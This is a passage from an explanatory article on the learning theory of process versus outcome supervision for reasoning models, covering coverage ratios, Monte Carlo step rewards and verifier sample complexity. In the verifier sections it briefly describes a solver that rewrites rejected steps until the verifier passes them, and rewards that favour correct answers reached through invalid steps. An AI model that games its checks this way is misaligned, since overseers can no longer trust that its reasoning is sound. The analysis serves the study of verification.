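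Theorists usually model a solution as a Markov decision process. At each of H steps (H is the horizon), the solver is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. In the running example, the state might be the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7) and the action might be multiplying out the bracket. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the solver got there.

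Each action earns a reward. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, like a teacher who writes a mark beside each line. Outcome supervision reveals only the total, like a teacher who writes "4 out of 6" at the bottom. The learner can read every line in both cases. (*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) concerns a different comparison, between a learner who sees an expert's whole chains and one who sees only the final answers.)

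### A theorem in favour of outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner who has a fixed set of past attempts and cannot make new ones. Their method turns outcome data into step data:

1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. From a list of candidate reward functions, choose the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals in the first half. "Most closely" means with the smallest sum of squared differences, as in ordinary least-squares fitting.
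3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Pass the result to any learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

Their theorem limits the error that this introduces. For any policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(F/δ) / N)

- J(π) is the average total reward that π really earns, and Ĵ(π) is the average that the fitted rewards predict.
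- N is the number of attempts used for the fit.
- F is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one.
- C is the coverage ratio, which compares what π does with what the data contain.
- c is a fixed constant.

Solving for N shows that reaching an error of ε takes a number of attempts proportional to H³ × C × ln(F/δ)/ε². Learners who see the reward for every step also need at least about C/ε² attempts in the worst case. Outcome supervision therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by at most a polynomial factor in H, not an exponential one.

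A polynomial factor can still be large. When Jia and colleagues adapted one existing algorithm to use totals, their guarantee required H³ times as many attempts as the original, or 8,000 times as many for a 20-step problem. They leave open whether learners need that many or a better proof would reduce the number.

### Why totals can be enough

It is surprising that totals suffice, because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. The fitted reward might be 0.3 too high for the first half of a solution and 0.3 too low for the second half. The total would match, but a new policy might combine first and second halves whose errors don't cancel.

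The proof rules this out for states that the data visit often. Suppose many attempts pass through the equation 5x = 6x − 14. By the Markov property, any route to that equation can precede any continuation from it. If the fit's error differed between routes, a continuation's error could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Since the totals fit well, the error must be nearly the same for every route and nearly the opposite for every continuation. The errors therefore still cancel when a new policy combines the routes and continuations differently.

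The remaining states seldom appear in the data. If the new policy reaches each state at most C times as often as that state appears in the data, the policy seldom reaches these states either.

The theorem helps a learner choose a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward for each step is correct. For example, raising the reward of every possible first step by 0.3 and lowering the reward of every possible second step by 0.3 leaves every total unchanged. A low fitted reward is therefore weak evidence that a particular step is wrong.

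### Coverage

The coverage ratio C compares how often a state-action pair occurs under the new policy with how often it appears in the data, and is the largest such ratio over all pairs. A cruder measure compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, with one state and two actions at each step, so both actions lead to the same next state. The data come from a solver who chose each action by flipping a coin. The new policy always takes the first action.

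- For a single state and action, the probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio is 2.
- For the whole trajectory, they are 1 and (1/2)²⁰, so the ratio is 1,048,576.

The theorem needs only the first ratio. A straightforward argument would have needed the second, and about half a million times as much data.

### When the state is the whole text

A language model normally takes all the text so far as its state, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. If the state in the coin-flipping example also includes the earlier actions, the data reach the new policy's h-th state and action with probability (1/2)ʰ, so the ratio doubles at every step and reaches 1,048,576 by the last.

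The same happens in general. The last state contains everything that came before, so together with the last action it identifies the whole trajectory. The ratio at the last step therefore equals the trajectory ratio, and C is at least that large. C can't be larger, because the ratio for any state and action is a weighted average of the ratios for the trajectories that pass through it. The two measures are therefore equal, so the theorem loses its main advantage.

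The proof's method also doesn't help here, because it exposes compensating errors by combining different routes into a state with different continuations from it, and each state now has only one route into it.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They write that the state-action ratio essentially reduces to the trajectory ratio when the actions are tokens added to a text, and they point to robotics as a field where their bounds can be much tighter. The reduction is a serious limit for a paper motivated mainly by training language models.

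There are two ways to keep the ratio small. One is to change the policy only slightly before collecting new data. If the new policy makes no step more than 1.05 times as likely as before, the ratio is at most 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, for 20 steps, but it can reach about 17,000 for 200 steps. The other is to replace the text with a summary, such as the current equation. The summary must contain everything that affects later steps and rewards, including assumptions that are still open, and choosing it requires some understanding of the argument.

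When coverage is poor, the theorem no longer gives a useful comparison. Poor coverage doesn't by itself favour process supervision, because the standard guarantees for step data also depend on C.

### Problems where step rewards are exponentially better

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can make new attempts. They first show that outcome rewards are enough if some single distribution of data would cover every policy under consideration reasonably well. The guarantee is then worse than a comparable one for step rewards by only about a factor of H.

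Their second result is a two-step problem in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. The learner has to find a secret direction v, chosen from a long list of directions in a space with d dimensions. It picks a direction a from the list. Let a·v measure how close the two directions are, with 1 meaning that they are the same. The average rewards are

- first step: (1 + a·v + bonus)/3
- second step: (1 − a·v)/3
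- total: (2 + bonus)/3

The bonus is 1/3 if the learner has picked v and 0 otherwise. A learner who sees both rewards can tell from the second how close each guess is, so the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d². For a learner who sees only the total, the a·v terms cancel, so every wrong guess looks the same and the learner must try the directions one by one. With d = 100, the list can contain over 600 million directions.

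This is consistent with the first result. For each direction on the list, some policy picks it, so no single distribution can cover them all well. The step-reward learner still succeeds because the rewards follow a simple pattern it can use. Process supervision can therefore have a very large advantage where coverage is poor, as it often is for text. But the researchers designed these step rewards to cancel exactly, and there is no evidence that step rewards in mathematical reasoning do the same.

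A learner that makes new attempts can also get stuck if it first fits step rewards and then acts on them. Chen and colleagues give an example with two candidate reward functions.

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner who starts with the false function prefers action 2, takes it and receives a total of 0.39, exactly as predicted. The true function also predicts 0.39 for action 2, so the result doesn't expose the error. The learner never tries action 1, which would have earned 0.40. The remedy is to consider rewards and policies together, and to favour the combination with the highest predicted total that still fits the data. The true function predicts 0.40 for action 1, so the learner tries it and discovers the mistake.

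### Signals that fade with distance

Emadi reaches a less favourable conclusion about outcomes in long chains, and notes that the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover his setting because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with H. In his model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If the initial signal has strength Δ² and each step keeps a fraction η of it, the strength after k more steps is Δ²ηᵏ. Detecting a signal that weak takes about 1/(Δ²ηᵏ) attempts, so with n attempts a learner can assess steps up to about

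k = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. Emadi's example is a factory with 50 stages that tests 10,000 finished silicon wafers, with Δ² = 0.2. If η is 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages, so the final test can't reliably assess the earliest ones. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 and the final test is enough. Collecting ten times as many wafers in the first case would add only about 14 stages.

Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only up to a limit. If the results of any two continuations have a correlation of ρ, any number of them are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. Occasional step labels help more, because the signal's decay starts over at each label. When every step weakens the signal equally, it is best to space the labels evenly.

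How much of this applies to reasoning depends on whether later steps hide earlier mistakes. Suppose one wrong step always ruins the result, and a solver gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. Chains with a correct first step then succeed about 37% of the time, and chains with a wrong one never do. Ten attempts of each kind would almost always reveal the difference, even though the first step is 99 steps from the end. If the solver can recover from mistakes, the difference in success rates shrinks faster as the number of later steps grows. The ability to recover can therefore make a model's answers more reliable while making its early steps harder to judge from those answers.

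In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a more general advantage for process supervision. For chains of n steps, Guo claims, learning a verifier from outcomes takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning one from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The thesis's own bounds do not support this. With T examples, the bound on the error is proportional to n × ln(T/n)/T for step labels and n × ln(T)/T for outcomes. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the two bounds differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

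### Which step rewards preserve the goal

Monte Carlo labels are step scores estimated from outcomes. Call the policy that continues from each step μ. Three quantities describe its prospects:

- V(s), the value, is the average reward still to come if μ takes over in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the average reward still to come if the solver takes action a in state s and μ takes over afterwards.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a over what μ would have done. It is the "progress" reward from the section on process reward models.

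Jia and colleagues prove that, for any μ, a policy that maximises the sum of its advantages also maximises the true total reward. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. As with progress labels, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving the true total reward minus the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best.

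Summing Q can favour the wrong policy because it counts the same future reward more than once. In the paper's example, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second action earns either 1 or 0 in b, and either 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy μ would go to b and always takes the worse action at the second step. The table shows what happens if the solver takes the better second action.

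| Route | True total | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the sum of Q-values goes through c and loses a third of the available reward, because the sum counts the reward expected from c once when the policy arrives there and again when it collects the reward. Using advantages instead ranks the options correctly.

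The theorem shows that advantages are safe, but they may not be useful. If μ never succeeds from any state before the last step, the advantages of all earlier steps are zero, and the learner gets only a single reward at the end. Errors in the estimated advantages matter more as H and the coverage ratio grow. Because advantages preserve the original goal, they also preserve its faults, such as rewarding miracle steps when the goal is a matching answer.

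### What an answer key cannot show

Jia and colleagues' theorem concerns step rewards that add up to the outcome. If a valid step earns 1 and an invalid step earns 0, the total is the number of valid steps, so someone must check every step to supply it. An answer key gives a different total, in which every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the answer is right. The theorem can apply to that total too, but then it guarantees only a policy that gets right answers, whether or not its steps are valid.

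No one could prove a stronger guarantee from such data. Suppose two solvers give the same answers with the same probabilities on every problem, but only one reasons soundly. A judge who sees only N rewards for final answers from each solver can do no better than guess which one is sound, because the rewards have the same distribution for both.

1. Each reward depends only on the problem and the answer, so the two solvers' rewards have the same distribution.
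2. The judge therefore names the first solver with the same probability, q, whichever solver is sound.
3. If the first solver is sound, the judge is wrong with probability 1 − q. If the second is sound, the judge is wrong with probability q. At least one of these is 1/2 or more.

In the worst case, the judge does no better than someone flipping a coin, and this is true for every N.

Under outcome supervision, the learner can usually read the chains as well, so it can tell the solvers apart, but the rewards still don't show which one is sound. If one rulebook counts only the first solver's steps as valid and another counts only the second's, the same chains and rewards are equally probable under both, so the proof still holds. A judge that knows algebra will do better, but it must have learned the algebra from something other than these rewards.

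Exact agreement on every problem is a strong condition. Two sign errors that cancel in one problem will usually give a wrong answer in another, so a varied set of problems can expose a solver who makes them. But for proofs the condition holds automatically, because every attempt can end with the stated conclusion. It can also hold for habits that rarely change an answer, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.

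Even the number of valid steps is not quite the right goal, because a derivation is correct only if every step is valid. Suppose one policy makes one mistake in every 100-step attempt, while another makes none in half its attempts and ten in the other half. The first averages 99 valid steps and never produces a correct derivation, while the second averages 95 and is correct in half its attempts. Emadi calls this an objective mismatch and proposes first rewarding the number of valid steps, which is easier to learn from, then moving towards a reward for complete correctness as the policy improves.

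### How many labels does a verifier need?

If answers can't teach validity, someone has to label it. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many labelled chains are enough. Their learner has a list of M candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. Each training chain carries a label that gives its first faulty step or says that there is none. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new chains of the same kind is at most ε if the number of training chains is at least

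(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of chains matches all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). By the union bound, the probability that any such candidate matches every label is at most M e^(−εm), and setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both 5%, 337 labelled chains are enough. The same argument works if each label records only whether the whole chain is valid, but then the guarantee covers only that verdict, not the location of the error.

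The guarantee fails once a solver starts responding to the verifier, because the new chains no longer resemble the training data. For example, the solver might rewrite a rejected step until a version passes.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a verifier that rejects *every* faulty chain on most problems, whoever wrote it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, it can treat any departure from them as an error. The same formula then gives the number of problems the learner needs. If each problem has only one correct solution, a verifier that checks every step can also write the solution, by trying each possible next step until one passes. But most mathematical problems have many correct solutions, and this verifier would reject any correct solution missing from its references.

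When problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random for each problem, it can still avoid accepting faulty chains by accepting a chain only if every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. This works because the perfect verifier is among those candidates. However, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to M instead of ln M.

The researchers prove this with a case in which chains come in M types and only one type is faulty. The learner sees only correct chains, so each example rules out at most one type as the faulty one. With a million types and fewer than 250,000 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct chains has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting the faulty type.

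The learner needs far fewer examples if the candidates have the right structure. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, and each candidate allows a different subset of them. That makes about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of rules, not the number of candidates. The learner accepts a chain only if every rule in it has already appeared in a correct solution. One correct solution can confirm several rules at once, and the learner can then accept those rules in any other chain.
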